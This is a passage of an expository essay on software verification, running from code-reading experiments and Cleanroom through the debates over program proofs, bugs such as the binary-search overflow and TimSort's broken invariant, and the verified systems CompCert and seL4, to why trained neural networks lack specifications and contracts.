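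A tester could easily miss this fault. A one-element list goes through the loop body once and gives the correct result, so a single test can execute every statement without exposing it. Goodenough and Gerhart showed with examples that even testing every path through a program is not usually enough.

Working out the function of a straight run of assignments is routine, but for a loop the reader has to recognise a pattern, much as someone writing a proof has to find an invariant. Stepwise abstraction doesn't require a formal proof that the pattern is right, so its reliability depends on the reader.

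### Readers against testers

Between 1982 and 1984, Basili and Selby compared stepwise abstraction with two kinds of testing. Their 74 participants were 42 students at the University of Maryland and 32 professional programmers at NASA and one of its contractors, Computer Sciences Corporation. The four programs were a text formatter descended from Naur's, a plotting program, a set of list-handling routines, and a database of references. The programs ranged from 145 to 365 lines and contained a total of 34 faults. Most were mistakes programmers had really made, and the experimenters added the others.

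Each participant used all three techniques, each on a different program. Code readers had the specification and the source code but could not run the program. Functional testers had the specification and could run the program but could not see its code. They divided the possible inputs into classes that the program should treat alike, then chose tests from each class and from the boundaries between classes. Structural testers saw the code and wrote tests to execute every statement. They received the specification only after running these tests, and used it to judge the outputs.

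The average number of faults that participants found in a program was:

| Group | Code reading | Functional testing | Structural testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 professionals | 5.09 | 4.47 | 3.25 |
| 29 students, 1982 | 4.10 | 4.45 | 3.28 |
| 13 students, 1983 | 3.00 | 3.77 | 3.08 |

The professionals found an estimated 1.24 more faults per program by reading than by the two kinds of testing on average (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 1.75). They also found faults faster by reading, 3.3 an hour compared with about 1.8 for either kind of testing. Familiarity does not explain this, because they had mainly used functional testing in their work and learned about all three techniques in a four-hour tutorial. The code also had no comments, which made reading it harder.

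The students' results were less favourable to reading. Students in the first group found about as many faults by reading as by functional testing, and about one more per program with either than by structural testing. The second group was small and showed no statistically significant difference between the techniques.

Across the whole experiment, participants found on average only half of the faults in a program, and code readers found only slightly more. Readers did, however, have a better idea of how much they had missed. When the professionals estimated what percentage of the faults they had found, the correlation between estimate and truth was 0.79 for code reading and 0.57 for structural testing, with no significant correlation for functional testing. Basili (1997), in *Evolving and Packaging Reading Technologies*, recalled that readers correctly thought they had found about half the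 faults, while functional testers wrongly thought they had found nearly all of them. Even so, over 90% of the participants said afterwards that functional testing had worked best.

The techniques also differed in the kinds of fault they caught. Functional testers found about two-thirds of the control faults, which send the program down the wrong path, while users of the other techniques found fewer than half. Interface faults arise when one part of a program depends on a wrong assumption about something outside it. Readers found nearly half of these, compared with 31% for functional testers and about a quarter for structural testers.

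The list program contains an example of an interface fault. Its routines share a variable that marks the end of the list. The routine that creates an empty list sets the variable to 0, and the routine that adds an element at the end raises it by 1. The routine that reports the length subtracts 1 from the variable, which would be correct if an empty list started at 1, so after one addition it returns 0 instead of 1. No line is wrong in itself, but the routines follow different conventions. Someone who has written down what each routine does to the variable can see the conflict when composing them, which may be why stepwise abstraction helped.

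### Why later experiments favoured testing

Juristo, Vegas and colleagues in Spain and Uruguay later ran a similar experiment eight times, with 455 students at four universities. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading* reported the combined results in 2012. The experiments used three C programs of 146 to 209 lines, each with seven faults. Equivalence partitioning, which Basili and Selby's functional testers had also used, divides inputs into classes. Branch testing requires tests that take every branch in the code at least once, which is stricter than executing every statement.

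Six of the eight runs included code reading, and it did worse than both kinds of testing in all six. Average effectiveness was 79% for equivalence partitioning, 78% for branch testing and 47% for reading. Reading was far behind on two of the programs but only slightly behind on the third, which handles a tree of data. The researchers could not find any feature of that program that explained the difference.

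Part of the disagreement with Basili and Selby comes from the scoring. Juristo and colleagues gave testers credit for a fault if they had written a test that would expose it, whereas readers had to report the fault. A tester can look at a wrong output and not notice, and in Basili and Selby's experiment, testers noticed only about 70% of the faults that their own outputs revealed. Under the later scoring rule, testing would also have beaten reading among Basili and Selby's professionals, whose tests exposed an average of 5.61 faults per program, compared with the 5.09 that readers reported.

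The scoring probably does not explain the whole gap. If the students in the later experiments also noticed 70% of the failures their tests exposed, the two testing scores would fall to roughly 55%, still higher than the 47% for reading. The adjustment is rough because nobody measured that rate in the same way for these students.

The choice of faults matters as well. The later experiments had faults in initialisation, control, computation and messages to the user, but no interface faults. Interface faults made up 13 of the 34 in the earlier experiment, and reading had its clearest advantage on them. Experience may be another reason. Basili and Selby's professionals had worked in programming for ten years on average, and reading came out ahead only in their group. Juristo and colleagues warned that experienced practitioners might have produced different results.

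Taken together, the experiments give some reason to expect experienced programmers to find faults by reading that they would miss by testing, especially at the interfaces between parts of a program. They do not show that reading is generally better or worse than testing. All the programs were short and written by people, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to large systems or to code written by a language model.

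### Cleanroom

After the experiment with professionals, NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory made code reading part of its normal process. To the surprise of Basili and his colleagues, this had very little effect on the number of defects. One possible explanation was that programmers read carelessly because they expected testing to catch whatever they missed. In a further experiment, people who knew they could not test afterwards did read more effectively than people who knew they could.

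Mills had already proposed a way of developing software, the Cleanroom approach, that removed the temptation. Developers verify their code by stepwise abstraction and are not allowed to test it. A separate team is the first to run it.

Basili and two colleagues tried this at the University of Maryland with 15 teams of three students. Each team wrote an electronic message system of about 1,500 lines. Ten teams used Cleanroom and five did not. Every team could submit its program to an independent tester three to five times. The Cleanroom teams' programs met the requirements more completely and passed a higher percentage of the tests. Most of the Cleanroom developers missed being able to run their programs, but said they would use the approach again.

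NASA then used Cleanroom on a 40,000-line ground-support system for spacecraft. Developers spent about half of their coding time reading, compared with the usual 10%, and two people read all the code. The failure rate in testing was 25% lower than normal for the laboratory, and productivity was about 30% higher. Much of the productivity gain came from easier repairs, since 95% of the faults took less than an hour to fix, compared with the usual 58%.

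The next three projects had mixed results. The second also had a reduced error rate but was less productive than the first. The third, a 160,000-line system that a contractor built at another site, seemed less successful on both measures. The fourth, also a large system built by a contractor, had very good results. NASA compared these projects with its past averages rather than having a second team build each system in the ordinary way. Cleanroom also changed several things at once, including the training, the time spent reading and who did the testing. The projects are therefore better evidence that teams can build working software this way than that stepwise abstraction caused the improvement.

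The first NASA project also suggested that a careful reader can miss many faults. Both readers had learned stepwise abstraction, but only 26% of the faults were found by both. Basili had expected more agreement and concluded that the readers were not applying the technique as well as they should have.

Suppose the 26% means that both readers found 26% of the faults that at least one of them found. Suppose also that they worked independently and that each had the same probability p of finding any given fault. Both would find a fault with probability p², and at least one would find it with probability 2p − p². Setting p² equal to 26% of 2p − p² gives p ≈ 0.41. Each reader would then have found about 41% of the faults, and both would have missed (1 − 0.41)², or about 35%. The share that both missed was probably higher, because some faults are harder to see than others and readers tend to miss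 the same hard ones.

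## Proofs of large systems and what they take for granted, 1977 to the present

A formal proof leaves less to a reader's judgement than stepwise abstraction does, but a long one is much harder to read. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that program verification was bound to fail for this reason. Their article grew out of a 1977 conference, and when it appeared, they could point out that nobody had yet verified a working system.

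### Proofs that nobody reads

In their account, mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process. They explain the proof to colleagues, referees read it, and other people restate it, generalise it and use the result. This process also exposes errors. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ, and Percy Heawood found the flaw eleven years later.

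De Millo and colleagues argued that nobody would read program proofs, because they are long and dull. They imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines of proof with the message "VERIFIED". The programmer would have to take that message on faith.

They also saw no reason to believe that "a big verification can be the sum of many small verifications". Production software, they said, consists largely of patches, error messages and special cases. The payroll of the French national railway, for example, needed more than 3,000 pay rates. They argued that changing one line of such a program can wreck it in ways that nobody predicts.

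*Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979), a collection of letters to the journal, includes replies from the computer scientists Leslie Lamport and W. D. Maurer. Lamport compared a program without a demonstration of its correctness to a mathematical conjecture. Maurer answered the point about parts and wholes by arguing that, with contracts, a main program with n subroutines needs only n + 1 proofs, and changing one subroutine leaves the other n proofs valid as long as its contract still holds. He admitted that some ways of passing parameters cause trouble, and that the work was hideously expensive. He offered to prove a two-page cheque-writing program correct for about $10,000.

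De Millo and colleagues responded that Lamport and Maurer were confusing algorithms with programs. Maurer had described working out, a mile down the highway, why an eleven-line sorting program must stop, and rushing back to tell a colleague. De Millo and colleagues doubted that he would do the same for the report-writing code inside an accounting package. They also said there was no objective evidence that proving programs correct worked better than casual testing, which was hard to dispute in 1979.

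A proof checker is a program that confirms that every step of a proof follows from earlier steps by the permitted rules. It can check 20,000 dull lines as easily as twenty, so checking a proof no longer depends on enthusiastic readers. In *Social processes, program verification and all that*, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) point out that mathematicians also need this help. When Thomas Hales submitted a proof about the densest way to pack spheres, the reviewers spent three years on it and still couldn't check all of it, so Hales began a machine-checked version. Machine-checked proofs need not start from first principles, because they can use any theorem the checker has already accepted.

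A proof checker does not show that the specification describes what people want. Maurer conceded that "we have no way of proving what users want". Another correspondent, Joshua Turner, noted that a machine-readable specification is much like a program and can contain the same mistakes. People therefore still have to read the specification and the definitions it uses, and for De Millo and colleagues' payroll that could be a lot to read.

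### The program and the machine

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification* (1988). He accepted that a proof can settle what an algorithm does, because an algorithm is a logical structure. But a program running on a computer has physical effects, he argued, which no deduction can guarantee. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

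Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, describes the furious letters that followed and their better arguments. William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young agreed that a physical logic gate sometimes departs from the mathematical function that describes it, but said that if this made proofs about the function useless, physical science would be impossible too. Barwise thought both sides had blurred the difference between a mathematical model and the thing it models. A proof establishes something about the model, and the result applies to the machine to the extent that the model fits it. For computers, the model usually fits very well, because engineers build the machines to behave like it. Barwise worried more about models of a system's users and surroundings, because many faults arise in situations the designers never considered.

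Fetzer was therefore right about what a proof covers, but proofs are still useful. Paulson (2025) says in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who claims that verification makes testing unnecessary. Tests examine the physical machine, but they reveal little about untested cases. Paulson compares a computer system to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

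### The midpoint of a binary search

A model can also be wrong about a machine that is working perfectly. Binary search finds a value in a sorted array by looking at the middle element and discarding the half that cannot contain the value. It repeats this with the remaining half. If low and high are the first and last positions still in play, the obvious way to find the middle is

mid := (low + high) / 2

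with any fraction dropped. Jon Bentley proved a program containing this calculation correct in his 1986 book *Programming Pearls*, then tested it. Joshua Bloch used the same calculation in Java's standard library, where it ran for about nine years before it broke somebody's program. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, explained why.

Java's usual integers have 32 bits, and the largest is 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. Suppose an array's positions run from 0 to 1,500,000,000 and the value sought is in the upper half. The first pass looks at position 750,000,000 and sets low to 750,000,001. On the second pass,

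low + high = 750,000,001 + 1,500,000,000 = 2,250,000,001,

which is too large. Java's addition wraps round by subtracting 2³², which gives −2,044,967,295. Half of this is −1,022,483,647, and the program stops with an error because no array has a negative position.

Bentley's claim that mid is the average of low and high, rounded down, is true for unbounded integers. For 32-bit integers, it needs the precondition that low + high is at most 2,147,483,647. A proof using the rules of Java's arithmetic would have failed at the line that computes mid. Maurer had already written in 1979 that a proof is incomplete if it ignores the machine's word size. Testing could hardly have revealed the fault to Bentley, because it appears only in arrays of about a billion elements, which were far too large for the computers of the 1980s.

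The repaired formula is

mid := low + (high − low) / 2.

In the example, high − low is 749,999,999. Half of that, rounded down, is 374,999,999, and adding low gives 1,125,000,000, the correct position. As long as 0 ≤ low ≤ high, neither the subtraction nor the addition can produce a number larger than high, so nothing overflows. Bloch also suggested a fix for C, but it relied on an overflow that the C standard leaves undefined. He corrected it in 2008 after a reader noticed the error.

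### TimSort's broken invariant

The sorting routine TimSort went into wide use without having been proved correct. Tim Peters designed it for Python in 2002, and Java and Android later adopted it. De Gouw and de Boer, two of the researchers who tried to verify it, estimate that billions of devices and services use it. TimSort divides a list into runs, which are stretches already in order, and merges neighbouring runs until one is left. It keeps the lengths of the waiting runs in a row, adding the length of each new run at the right-hand end.

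The code's comments state the invariant that each length in this row is greater than the next one and greater than the next two added together. This means that the lengths, read from right to left, must grow at least as fast as the Fibonacci numbers (1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), so even an enormous list leaves only a few runs waiting. Java's programmers relied on this when they reserved space for 40 lengths for the largest lists.

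When de Gouw, Rot and colleagues (2015), in *OpenJDK's Java.utils.Collection.sort() Is Broken*, tried to prove the Java version correct, they found that the procedure meant to restore the invariant did not always do so. It examined only the last three lengths. Their example starts just after the program has added a run of 30:

120, 80, 25, 20, 30

The 25 is too small, since 20 + 30 is 50, so the procedure merges the runs of 25 and 20:

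120, 80, 45, 30

The procedure now checks that 80 is greater than 45 + 30 and that 45 is greater than 30. Both are true, so it stops. But 120 is less than 80 + 45, so the invariant is false at the left-hand end, which the procedure did not check.

After one violation the list still comes out in order, but enough of them make the row longer than the programmers allowed for. In *Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections*, de Gouw, de Boer and colleagues (2017) constructed a list of 67,108,864 elements that needs a row of 41 places, one more than Java had reserved, and sorting it crashed the program.

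Their repair also checks the fourth length from the end. In the example, the procedure then detects the problem with 120 and continues merging until a single run of 275 remains. Using KeY, a tool for proving Java programs correct, they proved that the repaired routine always finishes and never crashes. KeY found more than 99% of the proof steps automatically, but they had to write over 500 lines of specifications. They did not prove that the output is in order or that it contains the same elements as the input.

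Python and Android changed the procedure, while Java's developers kept it and reserved more space. They had also done this after an earlier crash, raising a limit for medium-sized lists from 19 to 24. Auger, Jugé and colleagues were studying the routine's speed when they found that the latest limits were also wrong and Java's version could still fail (*On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort*, 2018).

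Schmitt and Ulbrich, in *Proving JDK's Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct*, verified Java's other main sorting routine even though a comment in its source code states a false loop invariant. The routine did not depend on that invariant, whereas TimSort depended on its own to decide how much memory to reserve.

### Reasoning about shared memory

The TimSort proof used contracts, as Hoare and Maurer had recommended. Each contract also had to list the memory locations that a procedure could change, so that its callers could assume the rest stayed the same. Such a list is difficult to write when a program uses pointers, which are variables that hold memory addresses.

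Suppose x and y are pointers to cells containing 3, and the program performs [x] := 5, which stores 5 in the cell at address x. The cell at y still contains 3 only if x and y hold different addresses; if they hold the same address, it now contains 5. To show that the cell at y is unchanged, a proof in Hoare's original style would have to state that the two addresses differ. With 1,000 separate cells, there are 499,500 pairs of addresses to distinguish, and a procedure's contract would have to mention cells that the procedure never uses.

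Around 2000, John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed separation logic to deal with this. In their notation, x ↦ 3 describes a piece of memory with exactly one cell, which is at address x and contains 3. The assertion P ∗ R means that the memory divides into two pieces with no cell in common, one satisfying P and the other R. So x ↦ 3 ∗ y ↦ 3 can be true only if x and y are different addresses.

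The central rule is the frame rule:

from {P} S {Q}, infer {P ∗ R} S {Q ∗ R},

provided that S does not assign to any variable mentioned in R. To apply it to the two cells, start with the one that the program changes:

{x ↦ 3} [x] := 5 {x ↦ 5}

Taking y ↦ 3 as R gives

{x ↦ 3 ∗ y ↦ 3} [x] := 5 {x ↦ 5 ∗ y ↦ 3}.

The rule is sound because, in separation logic, {P} S {Q} also requires that S run without touching any existing cell outside the memory that P describes. A procedure's contract therefore only has to describe the memory the procedure uses, and its callers can add everything else as R.

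The same idea helps with programs whose parts run at the same time. If two parts use separate pieces of memory, it is enough to prove each part correct on its own, without the cross-checks that Owicki and Gries required. Parts that share memory need further rules, such as rules for locks that pass a memory cell from one part to another.

Separation logic also made it possible for tools to work out contracts on their own. In 2009 Cristiano Calcagno and colleagues published a method called bi-abduction, which Facebook later used in a tool named Infer. Consider a function that gives two cells back to the operating system:

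```
function discard(x, y):
    free(x)
    free(y)
```

The analyser begins by assuming nothing about memory. The first line needs a cell at x, so the analyser adds one to the function's precondition. That line removes the cell, so the cell at y that the second line needs must be a separate one that was there from the start. The precondition becomes "a cell at x ∗ a cell at y". A call to discard(a, a) cannot meet this precondition, because there cannot be two separate cells at one address. The analyser therefore detects the attempt to free the same memory twice without analysing the body of discard again.

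Infer can recheck a changed function without analysing the whole program, because each contract depends only on a function's own code and the contracts of the functions it calls. Dino Distefano and colleagues wrote in 2019 that Facebook ran it on codebases of tens of millions of lines, and that programmers had fixed over 100,000 of the problems it reported. Infer looks for particular kinds of error, such as memory leaks and the use of missing values, and it can miss some of them. Infer shows that reasoning from contracts can work on very large programs, but only for properties much weaker than full correctness.

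### A verified compiler and a verified kernel

In 1995 Hoare partly retracted his hopes of 1969. He wrote that the world did not suffer significantly from the problems his research was meant to solve, according to a column in Communications of the ACM. But within fifteen years, researchers had proved two substantial pieces of software correct, both of which other programs depend on.

The first was CompCert, a compiler for most of the C language, which Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed in France. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor, and a mistake in the translation can mean that properties proved of the original no longer hold. Leroy proved that if CompCert produces code for a program that never does anything C leaves undefined, the code behaves as the program permits, where behavior means inputs, outputs and whether the program stops.

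This specification avoids much of the difficulty that De Millo and colleagues described, because the source program defines the correct behaviour. The proof is also compositional. The 2009 version of the compiler had 14 passes, each of which rewrote the program in some limited way. Leroy proved that every pass preserves the program's behaviour, then combined these proofs to show that the whole compiler does too.

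The second was seL4, an operating system kernel, the part that controls memory and decides which programs may communicate. Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia announced its proof in 2009. They wrote an abstract specification of what each kernel operation should do, then a more detailed version with the data structures and algorithms, and finally the C code. They proved that the detailed version does only what the abstract one allows and that the C code does only what the detailed one allows, so the C code meets the abstract specification. This means, for example, that no request from a user's program can crash the kernel.

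The figures below are those published in 2009. Both teams had a proof checker confirm every step, Coq for CompCert and Isabelle for seL4.

| | CompCert | seL4 |
|---|---|---|
| Verified code | about 5,900 lines | 8,700 lines of C |
| Proof | about 32,000 lines | about 200,000 lines |
| Effort | about 3 person-years | about 20 person-years, including 9 on reusable tools and methods |

De Millo and colleagues had imagined 67 lines of proof for every line of code. The actual figure was about 5 for CompCert and 23 for seL4, though these numbers are not strictly comparable, since the CompCert code is in a compact mathematical language that is easier to reason about than C. The proofs still took far more work than the programming. Designing and writing seL4 took only about 2.2 person-years, and proving it correct took five times as much, not counting the work on reusable tools.

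The proof did find faults. Earlier testing and analysis of the C code had found 16 defects, and the verification found another 144.

A proof's trusted base is everything it assumes without proving. For seL4 in 2009, this included the hardware, the C compiler, the code that starts the kernel, about 600 lines of assembly language and the handling of the processor's caches. It also included Isabelle's core and, in a different way, the abstract specification, since nobody can prove that it describes the kernel people need. In 2013 Thomas Sewell and colleagues removed the compiler from the trusted base for one type of processor by checking the compiled kernel directly against the meaning of its C code.

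The seL4 developers still test the kernel. Klein told Paulson that they test the code the proof assumes to be correct and the configurations it does not cover. They also measure timing, run the kernel with other software, and check that its operations are the ones they intended.

### Looking for bugs in verified systems

If proofs work as expected, bug hunters should find faults in the trusted base and not in the verified code. Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested C compilers this way in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled every program with several compilers and compared the results, since any disagreement meant at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested had some.

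Six of the faults that made CompCert translate programs wrongly were in its front end, which reads the C source and prepares it for the verified passes. One concerned the expression −1 <= (1 && x). The part in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true. CompCert treated both sides as unsigned numbers, which turned −1 into 4,294,967,295 and made the comparison false. Leroy had not verified the front end, and he later extended the proof to cover such conversions.

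Two other bugs arose because the proof's model of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the instruction has only 16 bits for that number, so it cannot hold a value below −32,768. The assembler, the program that turns instructions into their final binary form, rejected the code.

Yang and colleagues found no wrong translations by CompCert's verified passes, although they found such errors in the corresponding stages of all the other compilers they tested. They also tested a later development version of CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no wrong translations. The contrast with the other compilers is fairly strong evidence that the proof prevented a kind of fault that ordinary development does not.

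Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). A distributed system runs on several computers that exchange messages, and IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar each had a proof that the computers would keep their data consistent in a defined sense. By reading code and testing, the researchers found 16 bugs:

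| Place of the fault | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the system to the network, disk or clients | 11 |
| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |

Several of the 11 came from wrong assumptions about the operating system or network. For example, Chapar's proof assumed that no message would arrive twice, but Chapar used a network protocol that allows duplicates, and a duplicate could make the data inconsistent. One of the specification faults was in IronFleet, whose specification did not require a server to carry out each request exactly once, so a version that repeated requests could have passed verification. One of the tool faults could make a build program report success after the theorem prover had crashed.

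The researchers found no faults in the protocols that the proofs covered, but they had looked hardest at the boundaries, so this is weaker evidence than six years of automatic testing. It does suggest that testing is most useful at those boundaries. A tool they built to test the assumptions there could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

### Which part of the argument failed

None of these faults arose because a proof checker accepted an invalid step in the verified code. The binary search error and CompCert's PowerPC faults arose because the description of the machine left out the limits on the size of its numbers. TimSort relied on a false claim about one procedure, which went unnoticed because nobody had tried to prove it. The faults in CompCert's front end were in a part that had no proved contract.

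Most of the faults in the distributed systems arose at the interfaces between parts. The proof of the protocol was sound if the network and disk behaved in certain ways, but nobody had shown that the surrounding code ensured this behavior. Maurer's n + 1 proofs establish the correctness of the whole program only if all n + 1 have been completed and every caller meets the preconditions. The three specification faults are the kind De Millo and colleagues had warned about, where the program meets its specification but the specification omits something people need.

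## Why trained networks do not supply the premises, 2013 to the present

Someone could find the cause of each fault in those verified systems, such as a missing limit on the size of a number, because people had written the parts and could say what each was for. Nobody can say what most parts of a trained network are for. The classical argument requires a specification of the whole program, parts with intended jobs, and contracts between the parts. It also requires that changes stay local and that errors stay bounded when the parts are joined. Trained networks fall short of these premises in different ways.

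### A specification of the whole

Bottou (2015), in *Two big challenges in machine learning*, compared checking whether a drawn shape is in one piece with checking whether it looks like a mouse. Being in one piece has a mathematical definition, so a programmer can write an algorithm to check for it and prove the algorithm correct. Nobody has a mathematical definition of looking like a mouse, so people collect labelled drawings and train a network on them.

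Examples make a weak specification because many functions agree on them. Suppose a model estimates the temperature as w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the readings of two thermometers, and both were always right in the training data. Any two weights that add up to 1 then give a loss of zero, so the training data provides no basis for choosing among them. If the second thermometer later breaks and reads 0 on a day of 20 degrees, the weights (1, 0) still give the right answer, but (0.5, 0.5) gives 10 and (0, 1) gives 0.

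D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found the same problem in networks of practical size. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, which determines such things as the starting weights. They then tested the copies on ordinary photographs, heavily altered versions, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings.

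| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but their scores on pixelated ones varied about 24 times as much. A copy's ordinary score did little to predict its score on the altered images. The copies' scores were close on ObjectNet, but two copies typically gave different answers for half of the photographs.

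The 50 copies of ResNet-50 learned different things from the same data, so the data did not determine what a network would learn. Low accuracy alone would not have shown this, because a network can also fail when the data does determine what it learns. D'Amour and colleagues describe an earlier case in which a skin cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Those marks predicted the labels, so any network that fitted the data well would have used them.

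The same happened with ten networks trained to detect diabetic eye disease. Two of them gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four types of camera in the training data but clearly different ones for a fifth. The test had only 287 photographs from the fifth camera, but the extra variation among the ten networks is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). A larger image classifier, trained on far more photographs, did better than ResNet-50 on every altered set, but its copies still varied. All these networks are old by 2026 standards, so the figures do not apply to current models. More data narrows the choice of functions, but a finite set of examples cannot determine what the chosen function does with inputs outside the set.

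### Parts with intended jobs

Networks A and B show that even matching behaviour does not determine what the parts do. They agree for every x from −10 upwards, but their second neurons return different values:

| x | A's neurons | A's output | B's neurons | B's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 and 0 | 4 + 0 = 4 | 4 and 14 | 2·4 − 14 + 10 = 4 |
| −4 | 0 and 4 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 0 and 6 | 2·0 − 6 + 10 = 4 |

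A's second neuron returns the absolute value of a negative input, while B's returns the input plus 10. Someone who saw only the outputs could not tell which network produced them, but a proof about A's neurons would not hold for B's.

In a network with two neurons, we can tell from the weights what each neuron does, but in a large network it is not even clear that neurons are the right parts to look at. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, examined this question in networks that classify handwritten digits and photographs. For each of several neurons, they picked out the images that made it respond most strongly. One neuron's images were digits with a rounded stroke at the bottom, which suggests that it detected such strokes. But when they instead picked the images that gave the highest values for a random weighted sum of neurons in the same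 layer, those images had just as much in common.

The experiment shows that finding a pattern in the images that most activate a neuron is poor evidence that the neuron is a part in the programmer's sense. It does not prove that single neurons never have specific functions, because the researchers judged the similarity by eye. Later researchers have looked for circuits, which may combine pieces of many neurons.

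### Contracts between parts

Bottou's main complaint was that trained models offer only weak contracts. He imagined a product that recognises 1,000 kinds of object with an error rate below 1%. That rate applies to a particular set of test images and isn't guaranteed if users supply a different mix. A programmer who finds an unexpected use for a sorting routine can rely on it to sort the new data, however strange, but may get nonsense when using the object recogniser in an unexpected way.

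In Hoare's terms, y > 0 is a precondition that the caller of the division program can check before each call. The recogniser's precondition, that the photograph comes from the same distribution as the test set, cannot be checked this way because it describes a whole collection, and no single photograph satisfies or violates it. The postcondition has the same defect, since an error rate below 1% does not establish whether a particular answer is right. Joining two such models adds to the problem, because the second receives the first model's output. If someone measured the second model's 1% error rate on other inputs, the combined error rate may be well above 2%.

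A network's layers do have one precise contract, which concerns the shape of their data. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rejects a network before it runs if one layer's output has the wrong shape for the next. This catches a common kind of mistake, but it does not check what the numbers mean. The first layers of A and B each take one number and return two, so a shape checker would accept the networks with those layers swapped. For x = 4, both of the resulting networks return 18.

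Bottou wanted a stronger contract, under which a system would recognise a concept such as "car" wherever it appeared, but regulators now ask developers to state the conditions in which they tested the weaker contract. The European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026) wants evidence that a system performs its function reliably "within its declared operational domain". The declared domain gives the caller a precondition, but someone still has to find a way to detect when an aircraft has left the domain.

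### Changes that stay local

Maurer argued for contracts because changing one subroutine leaves the proofs of all the others valid. In 2015, Sculley, Holt and other Google engineers reported the opposite for machine learning in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, and called it "Changing Anything Changes Everything". In the thermometer model, for example, training that starts with both weights at 0 raises them together to 0.5 each. If someone removes the second thermometer and retrains the model, the first thermometer's weight ends at 1 instead of 0.5, although nothing about that thermometer has changed.

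Even repairing a part can do harm. If a thermometer always reads 2 degrees too high, a model trained on its readings will learn to subtract 2. When somebody fixes the thermometer, the model's answers become 2 degrees too low. Ordinary programs can also come to depend on another component's mistakes, but programmers can consult a contract to see which side to change, whereas the model was trained only on the readings. Sculley and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of such an input until someone has checked the new version, though the model then runs on old data for a while.

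Sculley and colleagues also point out that making one model more accurate can make a group of models less accurate. Suppose three models vote on 100 inputs. Each is wrong on 10 of them, and no two are wrong on the same input, so the majority is always right. An engineer then improves one model so that it is wrong on only 5 inputs, but a second model is also wrong on those 5. The vote now fails on them, so the group's accuracy falls from 100% to 95% even though the improved model's accuracy rose from 90% to 95%.

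Bottou gave an example in which the parts affect each other through the users. A red team writes code that recommends items on a web page and shows a few random ones to discover what people like. A blue team's code chooses the fonts, and learns to print unpopular items in small type. The random items are mostly unpopular, so the blue team's code prints them small and they get even fewer clicks. The red team concludes there is little left to discover and cuts back on random items. Each team has acted sensibly, and reading either team's code alone would not reveal the problem.

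### Errors that stay bounded

A small error in one part of a program is tolerable if the other parts cannot magnify it much. Szegedy and colleagues found that networks can greatly magnify tiny changes to their input. They took images that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label for each, and used optimisation to search for the smallest change that would make the network give that label. They succeeded with every image they tried. They made AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, label photographs of many different things as ostriches. The average change was about 0.0065 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, too small to see. They called the altered images adversarial examples.

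Random changes do much less damage than adversarial ones. One of the digit classifiers had an error rate of 1.64% on new images. Adversarial changes averaging 0.058 made it misclassify every image in its training set, while random noise of 0.1 caused no errors. Testing with random noise would therefore have made the classifier seem safer than it was.

The changes also worked, to some extent, on networks they were not designed for. Szegedy and colleagues trained one network on each half of the digit images. Changes designed for the first network raised the second's error rate from about 2% to 5.9%, or to 43% when enlarged to a size of 0.1. Random noise of that size gave an error rate of 2.7%. The weakness therefore cannot be due only to the particular weights of one network.

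In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples mainly to the way networks add up their inputs. For example, a neuron might add the 784 pixels of a digit image, each multiplied by a weight of 1 or −1. An attacker who raises every pixel with weight 1 by 0.01 and lowers every pixel with weight −1 by 0.01 changes the sum by 7.84. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and the sum typically changes by about 0.28.

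Szegedy and colleagues also tried the compositional method. They calculated the maximum amount by which each layer could magnify a change in its input, then multiplied these limits to get a limit for the whole network. For the eight main layers of AlexNet, the limits range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. This argument from the parts to the whole is sound, but its conclusion is too weak to be useful. A limit this large neither rules out adversarial examples, as a small one would have, nor shows that they exist.

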